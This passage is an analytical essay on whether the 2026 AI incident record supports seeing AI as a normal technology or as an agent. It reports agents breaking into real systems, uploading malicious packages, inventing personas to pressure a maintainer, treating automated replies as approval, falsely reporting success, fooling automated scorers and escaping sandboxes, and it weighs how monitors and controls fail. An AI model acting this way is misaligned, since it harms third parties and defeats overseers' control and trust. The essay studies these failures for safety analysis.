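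The Australian government did not hear from OpenAI for 84 days about an agent that had breached a government system. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI's AI agent breached an Australian government system* (2026), the agent had been researching public spending on medicines. The Hacker News' *OpenAI Agent Bypassed Australian Medicare Portal Controls to Access Non-Public Files* (2026) reports that it got past the portal's controls and reached non-public files, but that no patient records were found among them. The Hugging Face incident is the exception in the table, because the victim noticed it. Hugging Face had locked the agents out by 13 July, and OpenAI (2026) published its first account eight days later.

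A wider sample shows similar delays. IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* describes a ledger kept by the AI security company Manifold Security. The ledger lists 59 publicly reported incidents, from July 2025 to September 2026, in which an agent did something harmful that its operator hadn't intended. The median time from an agent's first act to disclosure was 70 days. If that held for all such incidents, a count on 30 June would have missed more than half of those that began after 21 April, and a count on 31 December 2026 would miss more than half of those that began after 22 October. The true delay is probably longer, because the ledger can't include incidents that nobody has disclosed yet.

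Dates in databases can hide the delay. The OECD monitor's entry on Anthropic's break-ins is dated 1 September, though the break-ins happened between April and July. A chart of incidents by entry date would therefore show too few in the spring and too many in September.

More cases will probably be reported. In *Scoop*, an Axios report from late September, Mills (2026) says OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents. The unnamed sources counted anything that independent evaluators would consider problematic, a much looser standard than harm. About a week later, Reuters' *OpenAI Alerts More Than 100 Groups About Rogue AI Agent Activity* (2026) reported the result of OpenAI's review up to that point. According to IANS's *OpenAI alerts over 100 organisations of AI agent incidents* (2026), the company was still working through roughly 50 petabytes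 of data and had said this could take months.

### From damage to public record

A harm of this kind enters the record only if somebody notices the damage, traces it to an AI system that nobody had told to cause it, and publishes the finding.

In one of Anthropic's cases, the difficulty was tracing the harm to an AI model. Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software package to PyPI, the public registry of Python code. PyPI's automatic defences removed the package after about an hour, by which time it had run on 15 real systems. An outsider would have seen only one more malicious package from an unknown account. The transcript showing that an AI model had built it was in Anthropic's records, and Anthropic didn't find it until July. Hugging Face had a similar problem. It knew somebody was attacking it but didn't know who, and OpenAI had the logs that could identify the attacker.

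Companies that use agents in ordinary work may also fail to notice harms. In ITPro's *After recent hacks, enterprises need to gain control of their own AI*, Zack Korman, who runs the AI security firm Embroidery, says a business without good monitoring could easily miss what its agents are doing. He thinks the risk is greatest when someone gives an agent a long, difficult task and leaves it unsupervised. Paul Cragg of the security firm NormCyber adds that an agent sometimes deletes data or bypasses a control and then reports that everything went fine. Both men work for firms that benefit when customers worry about security, but agents are known to report success falsely, and this would delay the discovery of harm.

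Published incident reports are often incomplete. In Manifold's ledger, only 24 per cent of incidents came with a full account of the root cause, and 12 per cent with the exact model and version. An outsider usually needs the agent's instructions and a log of what it did to tell whether it pursued a goal nobody assigned or used unauthorised means to reach an assigned one. Without them, a case of an AI system pursuing its own goal could be listed in a public database as a software fault.

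### What an empty record is worth

We can estimate the effect of poor detection by assuming values for two quantities. Let λ be the number of serious harms that a framing leads us to expect over some period, and let d be the chance that each one becomes public. On average, λ × d harms become public. If the harms are independent, the chance that none becomes public is e^(−λd), where e is about 2.718.

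Suppose the agent framing leads us to expect three serious harms, and the normal-technology framing 0.3.

| Chance that a harm becomes public (d) | Chance of an empty record if we expect 3 | Chance if we expect 0.3 | How far an empty record favours the normal-technology framing | Belief in the agent framing, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 74% | 15 to 1 | 6% |
| 0.5 | 22% | 86% | 3.9 to 1 | 21% |
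| 0.2 | 55% | 94% | 1.7 to 1 | 37% |

If every harm becomes public, a record with no harms is strong evidence against the agent framing. If only one in five does, the same record should lower a person's confidence in that framing from 50 per cent to 37 per cent, even though the agent framing still implies ten times as much harm as the alternative.

The formula assumes independence, but in 2026 one discovery tended to lead to others. OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic's search. Irregular, the firm that ran Anthropic's tests, was also testing models for other developers. OpenAI says Irregular told it about related incidents at other labs involving the same test environment.

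In an extreme case, there is a one in five chance that somebody searches thoroughly and finds every harm, and otherwise nobody finds any. Each harm still has a 20 per cent chance of becoming public. But an empty record now has a probability of 81 per cent if we expect three harms and 95 per cent if we expect 0.3, so it is only weak evidence for the normal-technology framing, favouring it by less than 1.2 to 1.

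Nobody has measured d, and this limits what the lack of recorded harms can show. Sober argues that the slogan "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence" is literally false, and that a charitable reader should take it to mean that absence is usually weak evidence. Strevens (2008), in *Objective Evidence and Absence*, instead takes it to mean that absence is usually not *objective* evidence, because objective evidence needs likelihoods that have an objective basis. By that standard, critics who treat the lack of recorded harms as strong evidence and defenders who dismiss it are both relying on a guess about d.

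The dates of the break-ins improve the guess slightly. None of the four cases from January to June was public by 30 June, so d was apparently low for that sort of event at that time. All four were public later in the year, so d also depends heavily on how long we wait. Four cases are a tiny sample, and the sample leaves out any break-in that is still secret.

### What the monitors say they miss

The organisations that collect incidents are fairly open about what they miss. Shaffer Shane and colleagues, who searched only X, expect that they would find more incidents on other sites, such as Reddit. They also explain why databases built on news reports tend to miss agent incidents. Journalists favour stories that are novel or emotional, or that involve a death, whereas most agent incidents so far have damaged files and software. A report can also take months to reach a database.

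Users can post only the deceptions they catch. Shaffer Shane and colleagues found no clear case of unfaithful reasoning, where a model's written reasoning differs from the process that produced its answer. They suggest that such cases may be too subtle to notice outside an experiment. Their method is therefore best at finding clumsy systems and would probably miss a competent deceiver, the kind of system that worries people most.

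METR's catalogue has the same bias, because it includes only incidents that somebody caught. METR found that routine monitoring, if applied, could have caught all 44 of them, but this doesn't show that monitoring could catch the kinds of incidents nobody has noticed. METR acknowledges the problem and says it "cannot rule out" much more severe incidents.

METR also let companies withdraw from its examination of the big developers without any public announcement. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI stayed to the end, but outsiders can't tell whether a fifth company joined and then left.

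Detection may also be getting harder. Ritika Verma of the Institute for Security and Technology, an American policy organisation, argues in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* (2026) that the ability to detect loss of control hasn't kept pace with what AI systems can do. If Verma is right, few reported harms in 2027 would be weaker evidence than equally few in 2025, assuming developers looked no harder. But they have been looking much harder since July 2026, so d could have moved in either direction.

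### Why unseen harms can't excuse everything

Large harms are harder to hide than small ones. The attack on Hugging Face was the most serious of the 2026 break-ins and also the one that became public fastest. In early October, after warning more than 100 organisations, OpenAI still described it as the most severe case it had found. According to Tom's Guide's *AI agents are going rogue*, the other activity included agents using exposed credentials and turning public wiki pages into message boards. Such activity is a nuisance and sometimes a crime, but not a catastrophe. If a power station shut down, the public would know within the hour, though it might take much longer to establish that an AI system was responsible.

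Free Press Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Probe Tens Of Thousands Of AI Model Security Incidents* notes that most of the incidents under investigation are not known to have caused real-world harm, and that a low failure rate across a huge number of tests can produce a total in the tens of thousands. In one set of adversarial tests, for example, Claude Opus 5.5 tried to escape its sandbox in 1.5 per cent of runs, a rate that would produce 3,000 attempts in 200,000 such runs. Digital Trends' *AI giants are probing ‘tens of thousands’ of security incidents* reports that some of the incidents come from ordinary internal red-teaming, in which staff try to provoke bad behaviour.

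Companies also can't count on secrecy. Meta confirmed in August that one of its models had broken into another company's systems, but only after the technology publication The Information had reported it. The Axios story came from anonymous sources. Users also have reason to post striking cases, because a developer whose agent has just wiped a database gets sympathy and attention by sharing the screenshot. A few such stories went viral. For dramatic harm to a user, d may be fairly high. It is probably lowest for harm to a stranger during a private test, where the developer has the logs and the victim may not know that anything happened.

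The attention that brings out real cases also encourages exaggerated ones. Shaffer Shane and colleagues point out that people can doctor a screenshot, though not a public link to a chat. They used Claude Opus 4.6 as a scoring model to narrow 183,420 posts to 895. If the model wrongly accepted just 0.25 per cent of the posts it should have rejected, about 460 of the 895 would be false alarms. The check against human ratings covered only 52 posts, where that error rate would produce about 0.13 mistakes on average, so it could easily have missed the problem.

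The real error rate may be much lower, since the researchers told the model to choose the lower score when in doubt. They compare their data to Britain's Yellow Card scheme, through which patients report reactions to medicines. A sudden cluster of these reports is worth investigating, even though nobody can verify every one.

False alarms don't change how strongly an empty record favours one framing over another, but they can greatly weaken the evidence from a record that contains reports. In the earlier example with d at 0.2, the chance of at least one public harm is 45 per cent if we expect three harms and 6 per cent if we expect 0.3, so finding at least one favours the agent framing by nearly 8 to 1. If the record also contains one false alarm on average under either framing, the chances of at least one report rise to 80 and 65 per cent, and the ratio drops to 1.2 to 1.

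So one confirmed case can be stronger evidence than a long list of unconfirmed ones. OpenAI admitted its role in the Hugging Face attack and let METR and Redwood Research read transcripts. It also brought in outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, to check its understanding of what the models had done. For many of the incidents on X, the public has only one user's claim and a picture.

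The most general objection to the detection reply is that it can explain away any record. After any year with few known harms, somebody can say that others happened in secret, and nobody can prove otherwise. To avoid this, the reply has to include a rough value for d, chosen before anyone looks at the record, and a prediction about what a proper search would find. If only one harm in five becomes public, for instance, there should be about four hidden harms for every known one, and people who search the logs should start to find them.

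In the second half of 2026, people searched the logs and found many small break-ins that outsiders hadn't heard of, as we would expect if the reply is right. By early October, OpenAI had found nothing worse than the Hugging Face incident, which counts against the idea that its records contained many undiscovered serious harms. But the company hadn't finished searching, and most businesses that use AI agents have never searched their own records in a comparable way.

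## Did human oversight keep the number of harms down?

Oversight probably prevented some serious harms in 2026, though nobody can say how many, and its success also supports the view of AI as a normal technology. The incident record reflects how AI systems behaved with filters on their behaviour, limits on their access, staff watching them and outsiders checking their work. Few harms could mean that the systems seldom tried anything forbidden, or that they often tried and were stopped. Those who credit oversight argue that the second explanation accounts for much of the scarcity of harms.

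This reply is easier to test than the detection reply because a blocked attempt usually leaves a log entry or a rejected request, while unnoticed harms can't be counted. Testers can also remove safeguards and watch what the system does.

### The same attempts, very different harm

Suppose that in one year AI agents make either 1,000 or 100 seriously harmful attempts that nobody asked for. All the numbers in this table are invented.

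| Share of attempts stopped | Harms from 1,000 attempts | Harms from 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 1 | 0.1 |
| 99% | 10 | 1 |
| 90% | 100 | 10 |
| None | 1,000 | 100 |

Ten harms could come from 1,000 attempts with 99 per cent stopped, or from 100 attempts with 90 per cent stopped, so we can't work out how often the systems try from the number of harms alone. A small decline in the safeguards could also cause a large rise in harm. If they went from stopping 99.9 per cent of attempts to stopping 99 per cent, hardly anybody would notice the decline, but there would be ten times as much harm.

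The reply therefore needs evidence that systems make such attempts when safeguards are weak. The best evidence comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models.

### What happened when AISI loosened the limits

In late July 2026, AISI ran seven models, for a total of 122 runs, to compare two simulated computer networks that it uses to test hacking skill. It gave the agents live internet access so that they could download tools, and it switched off the developers' classifiers, filters that normally block dangerous hacking. AISI's *Incident Report* says that in 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the internet, directed at real people and organisations.

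Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of those actions, in nine of its 43 runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in one of its 35 runs, and the other five models took none in their 44 runs combined. The runs weren't independent, however. Most of the actions were part of one sustained effort by a single Mythos 5 agent, and later agents found and reused accounts that an earlier one had left behind.

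In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project. It invented several people to press the project's maintainer to accept the code, but the maintainer refused. A member of the public who suspected the code opened it only inside an isolated environment. AISI's security staff noticed unusual traffic on 28 July and stopped all the runs within about an hour, though the behaviour had begun three days earlier. AISI found that no real-world harm resulted, but it says several cases came close to causing harm and that avoiding it depended on people being vigilant.

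These runs would therefore not appear on a list of harms, but they might appear on a list of incidents, since the AI Incident Database has an entry for them.

AISI says the agents were trying to complete the task it had set, so this is another case of using unauthorised means. The boundaries could have been clearer. The instructions listed the networks agents could attack and several systems they could not, but as OpenAI points out, they didn't cover how agents could use the open internet. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that the task had no legitimate solution. But agents also misbehaved in other runs where they had everything they needed to solve it legitimately.

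The agent might have thought the maintainer was part of the simulation. To find out, AISI gave Mythos 5 a summary of its actions so far, edited to identify the target as a real person with no connection to the test. According to The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institide finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*, the model attacked just as often. It could agree that an attack would be harmful and then carry it out, and it tended to conclude, wrongly, that the target was simulated. The maintainer's refusal therefore mattered more than telling the model the truth.

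Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that Mythos 5 began the attack in 83 per cent of Anthropic's own replays, while three other models did so in 0 to 13 per cent. Each replay started from a particular point in the original transcript, so the 83 per cent figure doesn't measure how often Mythos 5 would attack from a fresh start. The gap between the models is more informative, because it shows that not every advanced system is this persistent. Anthropic also says its internal systems would have flagged the behaviour immediately. If so, the same attempt under normal supervision might have produced only an alert inside the company.

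### The simulated attacks

AISI then tested three OpenAI models for supply-chain attacks, in which an attacker slips malicious code into software that other people rely on. The tests ran in a full simulation, where the models couldn't touch any live system, and the classifiers were again off. GPT-6 Astra completed such an attack on targets outside the scope of the test in 29.2 per cent of runs, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3 per cent of runs, and GPT-5.5 never did. GPT-6 Astra still did so occasionally after AISI changed the instructions to allow only listed local systems.

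GPT-6 Astra often asked for permission first, which the two older models never did. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. The 29.2 per cent figure was therefore measured with an overseer that never refused. A person might have refused and prevented some of those attacks. But many companies that use agents will be tempted to automate such replies, because getting a person to approve every step soon becomes the slowest part of the job.

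None of these percentages is a rate for ordinary use. According to AISI, the main limitation is that a model may detect signs of a simulation and behave differently. This could bias the result in either direction, since a model might attack more readily when the target appears fake, or behave better when it appears to be under examination. The test also began in circumstances likely to produce trouble. AISI drew on earlier incidents to design it, and Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain* describes the model receiving a summary of failed attempts before it proposed the attack. The test covered three models from one developer in one simulation. The ranking of the models is probably more reliable than the percentages, because all three faced the same setup.

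### Tests and ordinary use

Most of the serious events of 2026 happened in tests whose limits had been reduced or set up wrongly. OpenAI had switched off the usual blocks on hacking before its agents attacked Hugging Face. Anthropic reports that Claude's four break-ins all happened in tests built by the same outside partner. The instructions wrongly stated that Claude had no internet access, and the safeguards used in released models were off. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) describes further cases from July, which two independent testers disclosed in August.

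In ordinary use, the damage was mostly deleted files and broken systems, and occasionally a stolen place in a gym class. AISI sees no clear indication of behaviour like its July incident outside testing. People use AI systems far more for ordinary work than in hacking tests, so if serious attempts were as common per use in both and as likely to succeed, most of the serious harm would have come from ordinary work. According to the oversight reply, it didn't because ordinary users get the model with its safeguards on.

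But the tasks in these tests also differ from ordinary use. In a hacking test, an agent has instructions to break into something, often faces an extremely hard problem, and can work for hours. A request for help with a spreadsheet involves none of this. So the task might explain most of the concentration of break-ins in tests, with the missing safeguards adding only a little. Separating the two effects would require giving the same model the same task with and without its safeguards. OpenAI's rerun of ExploitGym with its commercial setup came close to this. If the steep drop in break-ins in that rerun holds up, ordinary commercial setups may make agents less likely to attempt break-ins, as well as stopping them when they do.

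Many people also run personal agents and coding assistants on their own machines with wide permissions and little oversight. The models keep whatever restraint they learned in training, and usually the developer's filters, but no one on the user's side checks each step. If agents were constantly attempting grave harm and only close supervision held them back, these users should have seen some of it, but they have mostly seen damaging mistakes. Human oversight is therefore a much more convincing explanation for the scarcity of hacking, where developers have built specific barriers, than for the lack of every other kind of serious harm.

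GPT-6 Astra's test results varied with the setting. OpenAI tested the model in realistic browsing and office environments and found it significantly less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to take misaligned and potentially destructive actions, such as making unauthorised transactions or getting round controls. AISI found the opposite ranking in its simulated attacks. *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, from the software security company Socket, criticises OpenAI's launch announcement for leaving out the independent findings. Both results can be true, because a model could cause fewer incidents in offices while becoming more willing to attack strangers when someone gives it a hard hacking task and removes the limits. A public record made up mostly of office incidents would show only the improvement.

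### Systems that developers held back

After July, developers also stopped using or paused some systems. OpenAI had already stopped using the research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack. On 7 August, OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra, then unreleased, had reached the critical level for hacking ability in the company's safety framework. On 18 August it said it had paused deployment-focused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks. It kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra*. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026), Anthropic said it had halted external hacking tests and paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks.

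OpenAI went further in September, when it paused most other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. The Press Trust of India attributed the pause to an agent that had bypassed a network filter during training (*OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, 2026). The Associated Press linked it to agents probing American government websites over the summer (*OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*, 2026). OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests.

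A paused system can't break into anything, so fewer new incidents during those weeks would not show that the systems had become better behaved. The shelved release matters more, because if developers hold back the models that overstep most, the public record of incidents from ordinary use covers only the better-behaved ones. Someone who judged all advanced AI by that record would overestimate how well it behaves.

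The first of these pauses came in late July 2026, so they can't explain why so few harms were recorded before then. They also postponed some of the risk instead of removing it. By December, AISI had already tested a newer model, GPT-6.2 Astra.

Checks before release also miss concerning behaviours. Anthropic introduced a 24-hour review before wider internal use of Mythos Preview, an earlier model. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* notes that the most concerning behaviours appeared only after that review, while Anthropic was monitoring the model in use. The institute concludes that oversight should rely more on gradual release and live monitoring. Some harms may therefore be missing from the incident record because safeguards during use prevented them, even though no earlier check would have predicted them.

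### Success also supports the tool view

People who see AI as a normal technology can accept nearly all of this. If harms were few because people limited access, monitored systems and switched off what failed, then Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction came true. Anyone who defends the agent framing by saying that safeguards prevented the harms therefore concedes a large part of the rival view.

The details also support the view of AI as normal technology. The maintainer who rejected the malicious code was doing ordinary code review, which programmers already used against human attackers. AISI recommends tighter control of internet access, live monitoring and checks that a task can be solved. It still recommends standard security practice as the most effective response for businesses. An engineer could have recommended all of these measures after reading the logs, without seeing AI as an agent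 or having a theory of what it wants.

This success supports the normal-technology framing only to the extent that it was less likely under the agent framing. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose controls had a 90 per cent chance of preventing a disaster at 2026 levels of capability if the normal-technology framing is right, and a 70 per cent chance if the agent framing is right. Success would then favour the normal-technology framing by nine to seven, moving someone who began at even odds to about 56 per cent. The 70 per cent figure shouldn't be much lower, because proponents of the agent framing mostly expected control to fail later, and METR's spring assessment also suggested that agents couldn't withstand a determined effort to shut them down.

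Oversight also succeeded only in part. Controls failed at Hugging Face and in Anthropic's tests, and AISI admits it didn't revisit its policy on internet access quickly enough as the models improved. Such lapses are compatible with the normal-technology framing if people learn from them faster than the systems improve.

### Whether the same safeguards keep working

The two sides disagree most about the years ahead. Those who see AI as a normal technology expect control to remain an engineering problem that people solve as they go, with better tools each year. Those who see it as an agent expect more capable systems to be better at finding gaps in safeguards, so a safeguard that worked on one model may fail on the next.

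In AISI's simulations, GPT-6 Astra completed attacks about 4.6 times as often as GPT-5.6 Sol. If attempts in real use rose by that factor, the share getting past safeguards would have to fall by the same factor to keep harm from rising, for example from 1 per cent to about 0.2 per cent. Nobody knows whether the simulated rates carry over to real use, and OpenAI's office tests suggest that attempts are falling in some settings.

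There is clearer evidence that hacking ability is rising. On 1 December, AISI reported results from Zero Energy, its hardest simulated company network, which has no deliberately planted way in. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra took control in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it finished, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The models were assigned this attack, so the results don't show what they would do unasked. A setup error also gave them a better starting position than AISI had intended.

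Some automated defences on the test network held against one AI model but failed against its successors. The network had no security team, human or AI, to respond to an intrusion, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026), so the test didn't measure human oversight. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre cautioned that the test doesn't show that a model could evade a capable team.

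Some safeguards should last longer than others. Maintainers will find it harder to spot a fake contributor as models become more persuasive. Reading a model's written reasoning has a similar weakness, and OpenAI says its results for GPT-6 Astra underline the need for other ways to check a model's alignment. Keeping a machine disconnected from the outside doesn't require anyone to outwit the model, so it should be harder to defeat by persuasion than a maintainer's judgment, though AISI warns that even sandboxes may become less reliable as models get better at escaping them.

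The strongest restrictions also make an agent less useful. Narayanan and Kapoor expect organisations to accept less useful agents wherever mistakes would be serious. But AISI, which knew the risks better than most organisations do, still opened the connection in July because the agents needed to download tools.

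## What incident record would have told the framings apart?

To tell the framings apart, we would need to know what AI systems did when their circumstances changed: after they finished a task, after somebody corrected them, or when the same opportunity came up in unrelated work. The lists people kept through 2026 mostly count incidents, and we can't tell from a count whether a system was careless or determined.

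Suppose a shop's till is £200 short at the end of the month. The cashier may have miscounted change or stolen the money. The owner can learn more from the daily figures than from the monthly total, because miscounting would leave the till over on some days and short on others, while theft would never leave it over. If the shortages follow the cashier to another till, or if somebody has altered the receipts, carelessness becomes hard to believe.

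Totals of AI incidents have the same weakness, because both camps expected AI systems to keep misbehaving as more people used them and so would have predicted a rising count. Totals also depend on who publishes incidents. In METR's catalogue, 13 of the 44 incidents come from the system card for one model, Mythos Preview.

The details of a few incidents can be far more informative than the total number. As an invented example, suppose a year with 300 incidents has a 50 per cent chance under the agent framing and a 45 per cent chance under the normal-technology framing. That count would favour the agent framing by only 1.1 to 1. Now suppose that in five of the 300, agents doing unrelated tasks, such as accounts, garden planning and film editing, all secretly save passwords in the same hidden place. If that pattern has a 10 per cent chance under the agent framing and a 0.5 per cent chance under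 the other, it favours the agent framing by 20 to 1.

### Seven observations that could separate them

The expectations below are inferences from what each side has written, not forecasts that either side has signed.

| Observation | If AI is normal technology | If AI is an agent | If AI is a new species | Evidence through 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same unassigned goal turns up in unrelated tasks | Rare, since faults differ from task to task | Likely in capable systems | Likely, with survival or growth as the goal | Not established. Breaking rules to pass tests recurs, but passing was the assigned goal |
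| The behaviour persists after correction | It stops once engineers find the fault | The system finds another way to the same end | The system also resists the correction | OpenAI's agents rebuilt their message board after OpenAI wiped it |
| The system hides things from its overseers | Sometimes, by imitation or because training rewarded it | Common when overseers stand in its way | Common, and it protects other copies too | Common in METR's catalogue. In July the target was mainly an automated scorer |
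| It gathers resources that its task doesn't need | Rare | Some, if they help with many goals | Steady and growing | Many July agents took an interest in credentials generally, but for use in tests |
| It copies itself and the copies keep going without human support | No | Possible, but not required | Required | Not established |
| The behaviour vanishes once someone fixes an instruction or a sandbox | Usually | Sometimes | Seldom | Mixed |
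| Serious harm changes with capability, at constant use and safeguards | Falls as engineering improves | Rises if goals stay misaligned | Rises, and includes competition with people | Unknown |

The most informative record would probably show the same goal recurring in unrelated tasks, because a fault in one test can't easily explain that. A LessWrong reader of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* noted METR's finding that all or nearly all of the agents in the Hugging Face attack had started with ExploitGym tasks. The reader was surprised that agents doing other work hadn't joined the message board, and suggested that ExploitGym, with its many impossible tasks, was part of the cause. If the test brought out the behaviour, that fits the normal-technology framing fairly well. But agents doing other work may never have come across the board, or may have had no use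 for it.

A fix that works is weaker evidence for the normal-technology framing than it seems, because an agent that cares only about passing will solve a solvable test, just as an obedient tool would. To tell them apart, a tester has to remove only the misunderstanding and leave the temptation in place. AISI came close to this when it told Mythos 5 that its target was a real person outside the test, and the model attacked just as often. OpenAI's rerun of ExploitGym is harder to interpret because OpenAI changed the instructions and the surrounding software together, so we can't tell which change mattered.

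Concealment is more informative when we know whom the system was trying to fool. A system with a long-term project should mainly try to fool the staff who can switch it off, while one that wants to pass a test should try to fool whatever grades it, as the July agents did. Developers could test this by telling some agents that a person will read their logs and others that only a program will. If agents doctor the logs only when they expect a program to read them, they probably aren't protecting any goal beyond passing the test.

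Existing categories don't separate resources that help with a task from those that don't. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) counts an agent as overreaching if it acquires or uses resources it wasn't meant to. Shaffer Shane and colleagues define power-seeking as an attempt to get excessive or prohibited resources. Either definition would cover both a stolen password an agent needs for its job and one it saves for later. To tell them apart, an investigator would have to check what the agent did with the password after the job ended.

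The relation between harm and capability is the hardest to measure, because several things change at once. Roughly,

harm = number of tasks × attempts per task × share of attempts that get through × damage per success.

Suppose that over a year the number of tasks triples, the systems make half as many forbidden attempts per task, and the share of those attempts that succeed rises from 1 to 2 per cent. If the damage per success stays the same, total harm triples (3 × 0.5 × 2 = 3), even though the systems have become better behaved. Critics would be wrong to cite the tripling as proof that the agents are getting worse.

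Even with good data, many systems might fall between the framings. *Counterarguments to the basic AI risk case*, an essay from the research group AI Impacts, treats goal-directedness as a matter of degree. A thermostat pushes a room towards a set temperature, while a system at the far end would upgrade your house and build a mining empire to keep the room at that temperature. "Weak pseudo-agents" fall in between. They make an outcome more likely in familiar conditions but don't look for strange new ways to reach it. If most AI systems are like this, we should never see an incoherent system make itself more coherent, or training produce an agent unexpectedly.

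OpenAI's July agents don't fit that description very well, because they kept finding routes that nobody had shown them. But they did so while pursuing one kind of reward, and a weak pseudo-agent might look resourceful in the conditions it had trained for. So it matters here too whether the same drive appears in unrelated work.

### What a new species would have to do

A dog that steals a roast from the kitchen has shown that it wants the roast, but not that the town has a feral dog population. That would require dogs that feed themselves, have puppies and survive without owners.

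The new-species framing is harder to support than the agent framing because it includes all the same claims and adds that the systems multiply, persist and compete. It therefore can't be the more probable of the two, and evidence of goal pursuit supports it only indirectly.

Suppose someone gives the normal-technology framing a 50 per cent chance of being right, the view that AI systems are agents but nothing like a species 40 per cent, and the new-species framing 10 per cent. A break-in that is three times as likely if AI systems are agents of either sort would change those figures to 25, 60 and 15 per cent. The probability of the new-species framing would rise by half, although nobody had seen an AI system reproduce. Then suppose self-sustaining copies had a 30 per cent chance of appearing by now if the new-species framing is right, and almost no chance otherwise. Because none have appeared,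 the 15 per cent would fall to about 11.

METR's catalogue contains no cases of self-sustaining copies. Published accounts of the July attack describe agents using other people's servers, but do not report that agents installed copies of themselves there to keep running after their tests, earned money to pay for their own computing, or fought a shutdown because they valued their survival. Some agents ended their own runs to help others pass, which is almost the opposite of what we would expect from a species driven to persist, although worker bees also die defending their hive.

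Shaffer Shane and colleagues had a category for self-replication, which they define as an AI system creating unexpected copies of itself. An incident of this kind wouldn't be enough to show a new species, because an agent can also launch a copy to help with its work. The new-species framing would need copies that continue after the work has run out and nobody is paying for the computers.

The lack of such cases is weak evidence against the new-species framing if the systems weren't yet able to produce them, as METR had judged in the spring. But without such cases, the argument for that framing still rested on forecasts and analogies at the end of 2026, while supporters of the agent framing could point to actual conduct.

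### Scattered failures or systematic ones

*The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) examines whether a capable AI model, when it goes wrong, moves steadily towards an outcome that nobody wanted or goes wrong differently each time. The difference is like that between a dishonest cashier, whose till is always short, and a careless one, whose errors go both ways. The research came out of a fellowship programme at Anthropic and appeared as a poster at ICLR, a major machine-learning conference.

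The researchers gave a model the same task at least 30 times and split its average error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the right one, and variance is how much its answers differ from one another. Suppose the right answer to a multiple-choice question is A. If the model picks B every time, all of its error is bias. If it picks A, B, C and D equally often, then on one of the measures they used, half of its error is variance. Error-incoherence is their term for the share of error that comes from variance. It runs from 0, when a model always fails in the same way, to 1, when its failures have no consistent direction.

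The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family of open models at sizes up to 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The tasks included multiple-choice exams, 500 software repairs, and questions about safety, such as how the model would respond to being disconnected.

The clearest result is that the models' errors became more scattered the longer they reasoned or the more steps they took. Because harder questions need more thought, the researchers also compared runs of the same task, splitting them at the median length. The longer runs were about as accurate as the shorter ones, but their errors varied more. In one example, which the researchers chose for its variability, Sonnet 4 switched between two answers about being disconnected in almost every run. A model with a stable goal of staying switched on would have answered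 more consistently.

The results on model size were mixed. As the Qwen3 models grew, their errors became more consistent on easy questions and, less clearly, more scattered on the hardest ones. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained small models, with about 47,000 to 5 million parameters, to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. As these models grew, their bias fell faster than their variance, which means they learned where the target was before they learned to reach it reliably.

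If errors had become more systematic as the work grew longer, that would have supported the agent framing, since a misplaced goal should cause the same kind of error each time. Scattered errors look more like accidents, which fits the normal-technology framing and counts most heavily against the idea that a system is secretly plotting. The result on length therefore gives the normal-technology framing some support, at least for the models of mid-2025. The mixed result on size gives little support to either view.

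The findings of Hägele and colleagues are compatible with the Hugging Face attack, even though hundreds of agents went wrong in the same direction for days. Such consistent error, or bias, can arise because a model departs from its training goal or because developers trained the wrong goal. Hägele and colleagues believed their own tasks involved little of the second problem, but warned that it could dominate wherever developers specify the training goal badly. OpenAI did so when it rewarded its model for passing by forbidden means. The software repairs also stopped after an hour or 250 messages, so they provide little evidence about agents that work for days.

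### Objections to the hot mess

In *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, RobertM objects that this kind of incoherence has little to do with danger. A model that almost never fails could still score as highly incoherent on its few errors, while a broken model that always gives the same answer would count as perfectly coherent. RobertM also thinks the evidence on model size leans the other way. In the Gemma 3 family, errors became more consistent as models grew on four of the five question groups in one exam.

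In the comments under RobertM's post, members of the research team accepted some of the criticism. One suggested that "cross-sample error-consistency" would be a more exact name for what they had measured. Another apologised for sloppiness in the accompanying blog post, which the team then revised. In the new version, Hägele and colleagues describe the relationship between intelligence and incoherence as inconsistent, and say we can't learn much from their method about hidden or open-ended goals.

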